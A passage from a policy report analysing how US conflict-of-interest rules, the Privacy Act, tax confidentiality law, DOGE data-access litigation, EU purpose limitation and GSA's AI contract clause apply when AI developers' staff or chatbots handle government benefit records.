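Special government employees are exempt from only some conflict-of-interest rules. Section 209, which bans outside pay for government work, does not apply to them, so an adviser with this status can draw a full salary from an AI developer while working in an agency. The adviser still cannot recommend that developer's products there. Special government employees may also represent outside clients before the government in some cases where regular staff may not, and those who serve 60 days or less generally do not have to file public financial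 reports.

| Rule | Engineer recommends her employer's product | Engineer copies records for her employer | Special government employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 (criminal) | Applies | Probably doesn't apply, unless the agency is deciding whether to share the data | Covered |
| Nonpublic-information rule | Applies if she misuses inside information | Applies, with discipline as the main penalty | Covered |
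| Section 209, outside pay | Doesn't address it | Doesn't address it | Exempt |
| Limits after leaving | Bar her from representing her employer on that contract | Don't address it | Covered, though some limits depend on days served |

After reports that DOGE was using Grok, Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, said that Musk could have broken section 208 if he was directly involved in decisions to use it, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Richard Painter Quoted by Reuters About Musk’s Possible Conflict of Interest*. Musk was an official and owned xAI, which stood to gain. Nobody has shown publicly that he made or recommended any such decision, so the statute's participation element remains unproven.

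### Contractors

If the agency had contracted with the developer instead of hiring the engineer, most of these rules would not apply to her. Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design* explains that federal ethics law depends mainly on whether someone is a government employee. Section 208 would not cover a contractor's engineer even if she sat at the next desk, used the same account and opened the same 50 million records.

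Separate rules cover organisational conflicts of interest, which arise when a contracting company's other work could bias its judgement or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. Lawyers usually divide these conflicts into three types, following a 1995 ruling by GAO, which also decides disputes over federal contracts. In the first, biased ground rules, a firm helps write the requirements for a contract it then bids on. In the second, impaired objectivity, a firm evaluates its own products or a rival's. The third, unequal access to information, is the closest to this report's subject. It arises when nonpublic information from one government contract helps a firm win another.

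While rebuilding an agency's claims system, a developer's staff might see what a rival charges the agency for fraud detection. If the developer then bids for the fraud-detection work, the contracting officer should exclude the developer, give all bidders the same information, or require a firewall between the staff who saw the price and those who write the bid.

The rule protects fair competition for government contracts, and a developer that trains a model on claimants' records for a commercial insurance product is not competing for one. The rule might apply if the developer trained a fraud model on the records and then offered it to the same agency. But the usual remedy of giving every bidder the same information would be absurd, because it would mean sending 50 million people's medical notes to all the competitors.

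The government has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main rulebook for purchasing, since President Trump ordered an overhaul in April 2025. The order called for keeping only what statutes require or sound purchasing needs. Agencies adopted much of the new text before formal rulemaking, through temporary departures from the old regulation. The overhaul can shorten the rules on organisational conflicts of interest, but a 2022 statute requires the regulation to define these conflicts and give examples, and only Congress can remove that requirement.

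The regulation has also long covered the personal conflicts of contractors' employees who help agencies make purchases. Like section 208, that rule would apply to an employee who favoured her own firm's product. A contractor's engineer who only moves records does no purchasing, so whether she or her firm may reuse the records depends on privacy law and the contract.

### Bringing company staff into government

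The Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for up to two years, raises this question in practice. When OPM announced the programme in December 2025, it said members would work at the Treasury, the IRS and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, among other places. The first partner companies included OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google's public-sector arm. OPM later added Scale AI, whose main business has been preparing training data for AI developers.

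The published rules cover pay and shares in more detail than records. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, reports that, according to the programme's website, people nominated by partner companies are expected to take unpaid leave or resign. Members are expected to keep their deferred pay, with companies reviewing the details case by case. Managers on leave do not have to sell their shares. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that the government had "run down all the various conflict issues" and did not expect them to keep people from joining, according to Defense One (2025).

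In its opinion on these shares, the Justice Department assumed, at OPM's request, that the employer was a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers and that the employee had received the shares under a standard schedule before anyone discussed government service. It did not consider shares in start-ups or executives' pay packages. Some of the most important companies do not fully fit these assumptions. OpenAI, for example, was privately held when the opinion appeared in March 2026. The department also warned that new shares granted during government service could cause problems, and advised companies to choose nominees only after making any discretionary awards.

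The opinion also relied on the members' role. OPM said they would work on "discrete technology projects" and not make policy, which limits their power to favour an employer. But such projects can require broader access to records than a policy job such as deputy secretary, whose holder may never log in to the claims system.

The Department of Commerce's *Human Resources (HR) Bulletin #274, FY26* (2026) requires a detailed review of the duties before the department appoints a company's nominee, to ensure there are "no unmanageable conflicts of interest". Appointees may not work on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. The department also decides whether each post requires financial disclosure. It is good that these checks come early, but they follow section 208 and share its gap. The bulletin covers data engineering jobs but adds no special limit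 on the records those engineers may see.

An older scheme for exchanging staff between companies and agencies barred company employees from access to nonpublic information of business value, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021). That rule would keep the hypothetical engineer from opening the database, but it might also keep her from doing the work the agency hired her for.

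So far, the safeguard against conflicts of interest over records is largely a ban on misuse. Under the regulation on nonpublic information, an employee may open any record the job requires and breaks the rule only by misusing it. LawAI describes the general conflict rules as though they already prohibit employees from accessing information that could unduly benefit them financially. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported that Rob Shriver, a former acting head of OPM, asked what guarded against conflicts in the Tech Force and pointed to DOGE's approach to agency data.

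Other schemes leave executives in their company jobs. The Army Reserve's Detachment 201 recruited the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, and later executives from the internet company Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill, according to *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026). Reservists serve part-time, so their conflict is permanent, though their access may be small.

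Britain has tried company funding instead of company staff. In 2025 Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national AI institute, for a year of fellowships that place AI engineers in government. The engineers do not have to come from Meta or own its shares, so they have less personal reason to help it. Meta may still gain if they build tools on the open models it publishes. British civil servants must declare shareholdings they could benefit through their position, and their code forbids using official information to further private interests. Like the American rule, the code restricts what people do with information once they have it.

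### PwC Australia

The best-known recent case of a company profiting from confidential government information involved tax plans, but a company could misuse personal data in much the same way. From 2013, Australia's Treasury consulted outside experts on new laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. One of them, Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting firm PwC, signed confidentiality agreements in 2013, 2016 and 2018.

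He passed the information on to colleagues anyway. Before one of the laws took effect in January 2016, PwC staff used the information to approach multinational clients with ways around it. The fees for the first stage of this work were A$2.5 million, according to internal emails. The tax office became suspicious when companies restructured unusually fast.

In late 2022 the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers, cancelled Collins's registration and barred him for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff in handling conflicts of interest, a mild penalty for a firm of its size. The serious consequences came after the Senate published 144 pages of the emails in May 2023. PwC Australia's chief executive stepped down, the Treasury referred the matter to the police, and the firm sold its government consulting business for A$1.

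The confidentiality agreements did not prevent the misuse, though they made it easier to show that Collins knew what he was doing. The first sanction came about seven years after PwC began using the information. The publication of the emails harmed the firm far more than the regulator's order did, so an order alone might not deter another firm.

An AI developer would probably be harder to catch than PwC. PwC had to share what it knew with clients to sell it, and the tax office could see how those clients then behaved. A developer could add claims records to a training set without telling anyone. However, it would have to transfer 50 million records by computer, which an agency has some chance of noticing, whereas Collins could memorize a tax proposal.

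### Who enforces the rules on senior officials

Prosecutors rarely use section 208. TRAC, a research group that collects federal prosecution data, lists two prosecutions for fiscal year 2026, though that count may not cover the full year. But much of the law's effect comes from ethics officers who tell people to recuse themselves. The criminal penalty makes that advice hard to ignore, and a mid-level engineer with a mortgage and a career to protect will probably follow it.

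Enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules is less certain for senior officials. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the attorney general works for the president. The official who made the appointment can also grant a waiver, and for a presidential adviser that means someone in the same White House. In February 2025 the White House press secretary said that Elon Musk would excuse himself from any contract or spending decision that raised a conflict, which left him to judge his own conflicts.

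The Office of Government Ethics writes the rules and reviews how agencies apply them, but it does not prosecute anyone. It has also lacked stable leadership. President Trump removed its director, David Huitema, in February 2025, months after the Senate had confirmed him for a five-year term, according to Sen. Slotkin's office. That August, the White House chose an acting director, Eric Ueland, who was also a senior official in its budget office. *White House Official Doubling as Ethics Czar Sparks Concern*, from the watchdog group POGO, reported fears that the dual role would compromise the ethics office's work.

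Ueland left the ethics post in early December 2025, and the legal time limit on acting directors then expired. Schiff (2026) complained about this the following May in *Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WH on OGE Director Vacancy*. Trump nominated Michael Chamberlain for the post in June. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* lists a hearing on 19 November 2026 for Chamberlain and for Ueland, Trump's choice to head GAO. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he will lead the auditors who could not establish how much access DOGE had.

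The office's staff kept working during the vacancy, reviewing dozens of agencies in 2026 and making 14 recommendations to the Education Department alone. Routine reviews can fix missing forms and late training, but they are a weak check on someone with the president's support.

Outside groups can complain to an agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The ethics group CREW did so in August 2026. *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* alleges that Kupor, who came to government from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had a financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner. Section 208 may well cover that conduct. CREW could use shareholdings and public statements as evidence, but an outside group would have no such evidence of an engineer copying records unless the agency's own systems had recorded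 it.

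## Privacy law and who may see the records

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers an engineer who copies a claims database for her employer, even if the main conflict-of-interest statute does not. She would violate the Act by handing over the records without the claimants' consent. The Act does much less to keep her from opening the records, because moving them is her job. It also puts almost no duties on a company that already has a copy.

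In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, the federal judge Sooknanan (2026) traced the Privacy Act to public alarm in the 1960s over plans for a federal data centre that would pool agencies' records on each person. Congress passed the Act after the Watergate scandal. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so many other people in federal databases have no rights under it.

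### How the Privacy Act works

The Act applies to a "system of records", meaning records that an agency looks up by a person's name or identifying number. The agency must publish a notice that describes the system, including who may use the records and why, and must allow 30 days for comment on any new use. The hypothetical agency's claims database qualifies because caseworkers search it by social security number. Publishing a notice would not prevent the engineer from getting access. A training set on a developer's computers would fall outside the definition, since no agency controls it and nobody uses it to look up claimants.

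An agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The ban covers any means of communication, so the engineer would break it by sending her employer a copy or reading entries out over the phone. An official who knowingly makes a banned disclosure commits a misdemeanour, with a maximum fine of $5,000, which is small next to the value of 50 million case histories. Claimants can sue the agency for damages, but the Act gives them no claim against the developer.

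An exception in privacy law lets agencies show records to their own officers and employees who need them to do their jobs. The engineer easily qualifies, because she is on the agency's staff and cannot move records without access to them. Her shares in the developer make no difference, since the exception depends on her duties. An agency that applied it strictly could still narrow her access, for example by withholding the medical notes while she builds the payment system. The exception does not allow her to pass anything on to her employer.

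An agency may also share records for a "routine use" if it has announced the use in its published notice and the purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected the records. Judge Sooknanan applied this test in June 2026 to SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. In May 2025 the government had connected SAVE to the Numident so that states could check the citizenship of their voters in bulk. The agencies published notices covering the new use about five months later. The judge found that the notices could not make the new use lawful, because the Social Security Administration had collected the data to run its benefits and record who may work, not to check voter rolls. She rejected the government's argument that the agency had not "collected" social security numbers because it issues them, and she set the modified system aside.

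On this reasoning, the invented agency could not simply add "AI training" to its notice and send the claims database to a developer. It would have a reasonable case for sharing the data if the developer were training a model to find errors in the agency's own payments. A general chatbot or a pricing tool for insurers has nothing to do with why claimants gave their details. However, courts require only a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purposes of collection and disclosure, so some judges might accept less closely related uses.

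Since 1988 the Act has also regulated computer matching, in which public bodies compare their databases, for example to find people who claim benefits while earning too much. A federal agency needs a written agreement before it shares records this way, and the recipient may not copy them or pass them on unless the law or the matching requires it. This would bar an agency from putting another agency's records into a training set, but it would not affect the engineer's copy of her own agency's files, because no other public body is involved.

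If the agency hired the developer to run the database, it would have to apply the Privacy Act's requirements to the company. An engineer at the company would face the same criminal penalty as an official, even though the conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, would not cover her. The rules are less clear for a company that only supplies a hosted chatbot. The agency needs an exception to the Act to send it a claimant's file, and would usually rely on a routine use for contractors. But if the company stores questions by caseworker rather than by claimant, it may not be running a system of records, so whether it can train on them depends largely on its contract.

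The Act also lets an agency release records if they do not identify anyone and the recipient promises in writing to use them only for statistical research. A developer might argue that training a model is statistical research, but that argument would be weak for a commercial product. Medical notes are also very hard to anonymise, because a rare illness and a home town can be enough to identify someone.

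### The stricter law on tax records

Section 6103 of the US tax code keeps tax information confidential unless Congress has named the recipient and the purpose in the statute, so an agency cannot create a new exception by publishing a notice. The law applies to current and former officials and to many of the contractors and agencies that receive the data.

The penalties for misusing tax information are also much heavier than those under the Privacy Act. An official who wilfully discloses it commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison. Wilfully looking at it without authorisation is also a crime, punishable by up to one year. If the hypothetical agency had checked household incomes against IRS files, the engineer could go to prison for copying those figures, while copying the rest of the record would bring only a fine.

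The tax privacy statute excludes data that cannot be linked to a particular taxpayer, but the Supreme Court held in 1987 that deleting the identifying details from someone's tax information does not take it outside the law. A developer that trained on "sanitised" tax files would therefore be using protected information, although statistical totals would not be protected.

The unions that sued the Social Security Administration over DOGE's access relied on the tax law as well as the Privacy Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. They argued that the agency had unlawfully let DOGE inspect the tax information it holds about people's earnings.

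### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to break down "information silos" by sharing and combining their unclassified records. He also told them to give officials chosen by him or by agency heads full and prompt access to all of those records. The order singled out unemployment claims, which the Labor Department's inspector general held under strict controls. The next day the department gave two DOGE members access to the claims system, which includes claimants' bank details, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (2026).

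A president cannot repeal a statute by order, and this order applied only as far as the law allowed. But the Privacy Act lets agency staff see records they need for their duties, and the president can shape those duties. If he tells an official to search every database for fraud, the official can claim to need every database. The DOGE lawsuits centered on this kind of claim.

### Did the DOGE teams need the records?

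The plaintiffs, mostly unions, argued that DOGE members were not really employees of the agencies whose files they opened and that nobody had shown why they needed millions of people's records. The government replied that they were agency staff and that their work, modernising systems and finding fraud and waste, obviously required broad access.

The best evidence on whether departments checked that DOGE members needed access comes from the case over the Labor Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS gave ten members access to 19 sensitive systems between them, including one with Medicare patients' diagnoses and clinical notes. Neither department refused a member access for lack of need. Labor's technology chief testified that staff skipped the usual questions about what the access was for because the need was "apparent" from the president's orders.

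Judge John Bates found that this explanation often did not fit the dates. HHS said that one member needed access to a contracts system to look for fraud and waste under an executive order, but he received it on 29 January 2025, about four weeks before the earliest order the department could point to that gave DOGE that task. Bates also doubted the alternative explanation, software modernisation, because the departments had offered no evidence that members were working on such projects in those systems. He thought the departments might still produce that evidence, and in March 2026 he declined to rule for either side on the Privacy Act.

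Bates also left open whether the DOGE members were agency employees. Courts in Washington look at a person's actual working relationship, including who supervises them, as well as the paperwork. One DOGE member held eight appointments at once, and Bates thought that so many posts would tend to align a person's interests with DOGE rather than with any one agency. Plaintiffs could make a similar argument about an engineer on leave from an AI developer, but it would be harder to win, because Bates was asking which part of the government employed the DOGE members, and the engineer has one government job and one government supervisor.

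In New York, the unions suing OPM over access to federal workers' personnel files argued that the agency's own officials had admitted that DOGE members did not need the records, according to a brief published by EFF (2026), a digital rights group representing the unions. In a motion also published by EFF (2026), they asked the court to stop OPM from justifying access by a "need to be prepared" for future work. An engineer could use the same argument to justify access to a whole database in case something breaks during a migration.

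Judge Denise Cote ruled for the unions on 20 October 2026. She found that OPM had violated the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to keep records secure (Trujillo, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, EFF, 2026). The government had argued that the access went to OPM employees (The Dispute Index, *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules*, 2026). It also said that no DOGE member could still see the records and that it had found no evidence of anyone extracting or improperly sharing them. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want her to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE members still have (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026).

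### The Maryland injunction and the appeals

The case over Social Security records has gone furthest through the courts. On 17 April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander replaced her temporary restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which is meant to protect plaintiffs until a case is over. The injunction let DOGE members use redacted or anonymised records once they had completed the agency's normal training, background checks and paperwork. To see an identifiable record, a member had to explain in writing why they needed that particular record and why an anonymised version would not do. Hollander also ordered DOGE members to delete the identifiable data they had already obtained.

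Under these conditions, the hypothetical engineer could not justify access to each of 50 million records, so the agency's permanent staff would have to move the real files. She would then have far less chance to copy them, even though none of the conditions concerns outside employers or shareholdings.

The regional appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, refused to suspend the injunction two weeks later. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE's access went beyond that of "all but the few most experienced and trusted SSA employees", according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). On 6 June, the Supreme Court suspended the injunction in a short unsigned order that allowed the team to have the records it needed for its work. The three liberal justices disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Social Security Administration v. American Federation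 of State, County, and Municipal Employees*.

On 10 April 2026, in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), the full Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction by nine votes to six. But nine of the 15 judges, including all six dissenters, agreed that the plaintiffs probably had the right to sue. They compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a patient's private journal after a psychiatrist hands it over without permission. The reading harms the patient even if the janitor tells nobody. Claimants could therefore sue over unauthorised access without first proving that anyone had leaked their files or trained a model on them.

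The plaintiffs lost because a preliminary injunction requires "irreparable" harm, meaning harm that a court could not put right later. Judge Toby Heytens, writing for himself and two others, said that at the end of the case the plaintiffs' members could seek damages, and the court could order DOGE members to destroy any illegally obtained data and any work derived from it. The evidence before Hollander in April 2025 was that 11 people inside the government had access, so such an order looked workable.

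Before the ruling, the government had admitted that the team had shared data through an outside server. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but did not take them into account, because an appeals court judges an injunction on the evidence the trial judge had. He also pointed out that the Supreme Court's stay had left the injunction unable to protect anyone.

Six other judges voted to throw out the injunction, mainly because they considered themselves bound by the Supreme Court's order. Judge Julius Richardson also denied that the plaintiffs had suffered any concrete injury, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). King, for the dissenters, wanted to use the corrected evidence and wrote that the defendants had given the trial judge "patently false information", according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the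 way for DOGE to access Social Security data*.

Heytens's two remedies, damages and destruction of the files, would work poorly if a model had already been trained on the records. The Privacy Act allows damages only for intentional or wilful violations, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that plaintiffs must prove financial loss. Few claimants could show that they lost money because a model was trained on their medical notes. Destroying the files would leave the model's weights unchanged. A judge might treat the weights as work derived from the data, but ordering a company to destroy them would be difficult unless the company was a party to the lawsuit. Plaintiffs who could show that a training run was about to start would therefore have a stronger case for an injunction than the unions had in 2025.

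### What has happened since

Hollander reopened the case within days of the appeal ruling and allowed the unions to demand evidence from the government. In the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026), the government argued that the case was moot because every member of the DOGE team had left the agency, and that the unions had sued over the decision to grant access, not over any later misuse of the data. On 26 June, Hollander (2026) refused to withdraw her order in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*.

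The government's second objection exposes a weakness in the Privacy Act lawsuits. A court can find that an agency gave the wrong people access to its records without learning what those people did with them. The evidence Hollander has allowed the unions to seek may show what they did, since the government complained that nearly all the unions' requests concerned misuse.

Cote had already rejected a similar argument in New York that the case was moot, reasoning that the government could return to its old practices if she dismissed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. In March 2026, a judge in Washington allowed federal employees to pursue their own privacy claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026).

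### Purpose limitation in the EU and UK

European privacy law restricts what organisations do with personal data as well as who may see it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect data for specific purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule resembles the American rule on routine uses, but it covers every use, including those inside an agency. It also binds the company that receives the data, and regulators can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

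An organisation deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one has to consider how closely the two are linked, its relationship with the people concerned, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Most of these factors would weigh against letting a developer use claims records for a commercial chatbot. The claimants had no real choice about providing the records, many of which describe illnesses, and the new purpose has no connection with paying benefits. Training a model to find underpayments at the same agency would be much more likely to count as compatible.

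With suitable safeguards, the GDPR treats reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. The regulation's preamble interprets research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A developer could try to bring model training within this rule, but it would still need a legal basis for using the data, plus a further one for health records, such as a research law with its own safeguards. The developer would also find it hard to describe routine training of a product as research.

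Britain has kept a similar rule since leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research to include commercial work that can "reasonably be described as scientific", which gives developers somewhat more freedom. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed stating explicitly in the GDPR that research may also have a commercial aim. Both changes make it easier to argue that training AI counts as research, but neither would allow a company to use records it obtained unlawfully.

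Under European law, when a caseworker pastes a claimant's file into a hosted chatbot, the supplier normally acts as a "processor", which means it may use the file only on the agency's instructions. If the supplier keeps the file and trains its own models on it, it becomes responsible for that use in its own right and needs a separate legal basis, even if its contract with the agency never mentioned training.

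## Contract terms that forbid training on government data

Little in US privacy law stops a company from training on a claimant's file that a caseworker pastes into its chatbot, so the agency's contract has to forbid it. The Office of Management and Budget has required such terms since 2025, and since October 2026 a standard federal clause has governed many government purchases of chatbots. The terms vary in which data they cover and bind only the companies that sign them.

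### What a no-training term has to cover

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI assistant, and the contract's only sentence on training is "The supplier will not train its models on inputs." When a caseworker asks about a reduced payment, the assistant drafts a letter from the claimant's file that mentions her wages and diagnosis, and the caseworker corrects a mistake in it. If "inputs" means only what the caseworker types, the supplier could use nearly all of this material without breaking that term.

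| Material | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|
| Uploaded or retrieved files | Argue that "inputs" means typed questions, and train on the claimant's file |
| Outputs | Train on the letter, which repeats her wages and diagnosis |
| Usage logs | Train on the stored exchange, including the caseworker's correction |
| Human review | Have an employee read the exchange and write a better answer to train on |
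| Evaluation sets | Keep the hardest claims as a test and pick between new models by their scores |
| Fine-tuned copies | Sell an insurer a model that the agency paid to have fine-tuned on past claims |
| Synthetic data | Have a model write a million invented claims that follow the real ones, and train on those |
| Subcontractors | Send the logs to a data-labelling firm that never signed the contract |

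Contract drafters can easily overlook evaluation sets because testing a model doesn't change its weights. But a developer that tests every new version on 2,000 difficult benefit claims will end up with a product that handles benefit claims well, and its rivals can't buy that test. Synthetic data poses a different problem, because an invented claimant may resemble a real one closely enough to identify that person.

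An agency does better to forbid any use of the data except to perform the contract, and to define the data to include whatever the supplier derives from it, than to list all eight items, because suppliers will find something the list omits. Under a general ban, the supplier has to justify each use. But suppliers have ordinary reasons to study their logs, such as finding faults and catching abuse, and a ban that stopped this would leave the agency with a worse service.

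### The budget office memorandum

On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It requires agencies' AI contracts to permanently prohibit suppliers from using non-public inputs or outputs to further train publicly or commercially available AI, unless the agency explicitly consents. The requirement took effect about six months later for new solicitations and contract renewals. It does not apply to national security systems.

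The memorandum goes further than the one-sentence term because it also covers outputs. But it restricts only training, so it would not clearly stop the supplier from keeping an evaluation set. A developer could also argue that a research model it never sells is not "commercially available". Because the memorandum is addressed to agencies, it does not bind a company until an agency has written the ban into a contract.

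### The March and June drafts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, released a draft standard clause on 6 March 2026. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, was for GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The draft barred contractors from using government data to train, fine-tune or improve models for other customers or for commercial purposes, according to the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026).

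The draft's definitions covered most of the items in the table above. *AI for Government*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explained that protected outputs included logs, metadata and synthetic data, and that "custom developments" included models modified through training under the contract. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) pointed out that a contractor needed written permission from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, to use such an improvement in its commercial product. The draft applied to AI that contractors used in their own work as well as AI they sold to the government.

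Industry objected strongly, and GSA extended the comment period and then rewrote the clause. In the 17 June version, which was still a proposal, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models and protected what contractors had owned before the contract. This version also let contractors withhold trade secrets and gave them a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

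According to PubK, a procurement news service, GSA's draft kept the ban on training and commercial use and the duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Contractors also had to encrypt the data, limit who could see it, and keep it on agreed premises or in government-approved cloud services, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*. But the draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so a caseworker who drafted the claimant's letter with a word processor's built-in assistant might have had no protection under it.

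### What industry wanted changed

By 3 August GSA had received more than 75 comments, some of which objected to the clause's scope. The draft applied wherever a model "processed" government data, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) called that wording ambiguous. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop models and to exclude retrieval and knowledge bases. It argued that firms building services on someone else's model probably could not comply. That may be true, but the invented agency's assistant works by retrieval, so BSA's proposal would have given the claimant's file the weakest protection where the supplier's software handles it.

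Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a better case. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft passed its duties down the whole supply chain, including to developers who had no contract with the government. Such a developer never sees the agency's data and cannot delete it or report its loss. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called these obligations unworkable for open-weight developers. An Nvidia executive wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

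The hardest question was what a supplier may learn from the government's use of its product. If an agency's caseworkers suddenly started asking thousands of questions about one kind of disability, the pattern could reveal a policy change before the agency announced it, even if nobody read any files. The June draft protected "government usage context" without defining it, and an essay in Lawfare argued that what vendors could do with such knowledge depended on the missing definition. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reported that some speakers at GSA's listening session in July asked GSA to exclude logs and metadata from the protected data.

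### The clause in force

GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It is a class deviation, a standing departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation. GSA's procurement chief, Koses (2026), explained in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that deviations last until GSA rescinds them or writes them into the regulation. Contracting officers decide whether to add the new terms to existing contracts. If they do, they must offer the company something in return.

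The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally. As Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which narrows the gap for word processors. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the supplier, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

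Will's account of the changes since June mentions no loosening of the ban on training with government data, and M-25-22 requires agencies to include such a ban in their contracts anyway. Hosting, support, security and maintenance firms may access government data only as far as the contract requires.

GSA's definition of usage context protects any record that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works, or supports a material inference about its non-public activities or priorities. Records can qualify together even if none would alone. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed nearly the same test in July, and Will (2026) quoted her as "obviously thrilled" in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Suppliers keep their technical system data and their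 own pre-existing material, including knowledge bases.

The deletion requirement is the strongest part of the clause for claimants. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", with all backups and derivatives (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, used for search. The contractor must document the deletion in writing. If the clause didn't name the weights, a contractor could delete every claims file, keep the model fine-tuned on them, and still say it had deleted the data. The duty applies "unless otherwise directed in writing", so an official can let the contractor keep everything.

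A contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model and that handle government data. This largely addressed Nvidia's point. To prove compliance, the contractor shows those subcontracts, written assurances from the subcontractors, and a record of the checks it made. It must use "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing these subcontractors.

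This is mostly paperwork that the company and its suppliers produce about themselves. The clause also gives agencies some evidence of their own, because contractors running AI agents must supply a summary of what the system did, including which sources it retrieved and which human reviewers had access, so far as the system records this. At the invented agency, the summary could show that an employee of the supplier had opened the claimant's exchange in June, but not whether the supplier had copied it into a training set.

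Reactions to the final text were fairly positive. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it a significant improvement on the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said it could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Much of the public argument had been about a separate requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA mostly removed that requirement.

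### What developers promise in their own terms

If a contract has no negotiated clause on training, the developer's published terms apply. In 2025, the business terms of four leading American developers ruled out training on customers' data by default.

| Developer | Promise to business customers | How business data could still reach training | Consumer accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of content to develop or improve its services | The customer opts in | Trains unless the user opts out |
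| Anthropic | No training of models on customers' content | The customer sends feedback or opts in | Trains if the user leaves the setting on |
| Google (Cloud) | No training or fine-tuning on customer data | The customer gives permission | May use chats unless the user turns off the saving of activity |
| xAI | No training on enterprise users' content | The customer opts in, with free credits as the reward | Trains unless the user opts out |

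OpenAI's wording is the broadest of the four because it covers using customer data to improve the service, which includes keeping a customer's hardest cases as a test. The other promises, read literally, cover training, or training and fine-tuning, and apply less clearly to testing.

A ban on training does not by itself stop a company from keeping the data. OpenAI normally kept business data received through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and in 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered it to preserve many chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. As long as the company has a copy, the agency relies on the company's word about what it does with the data.

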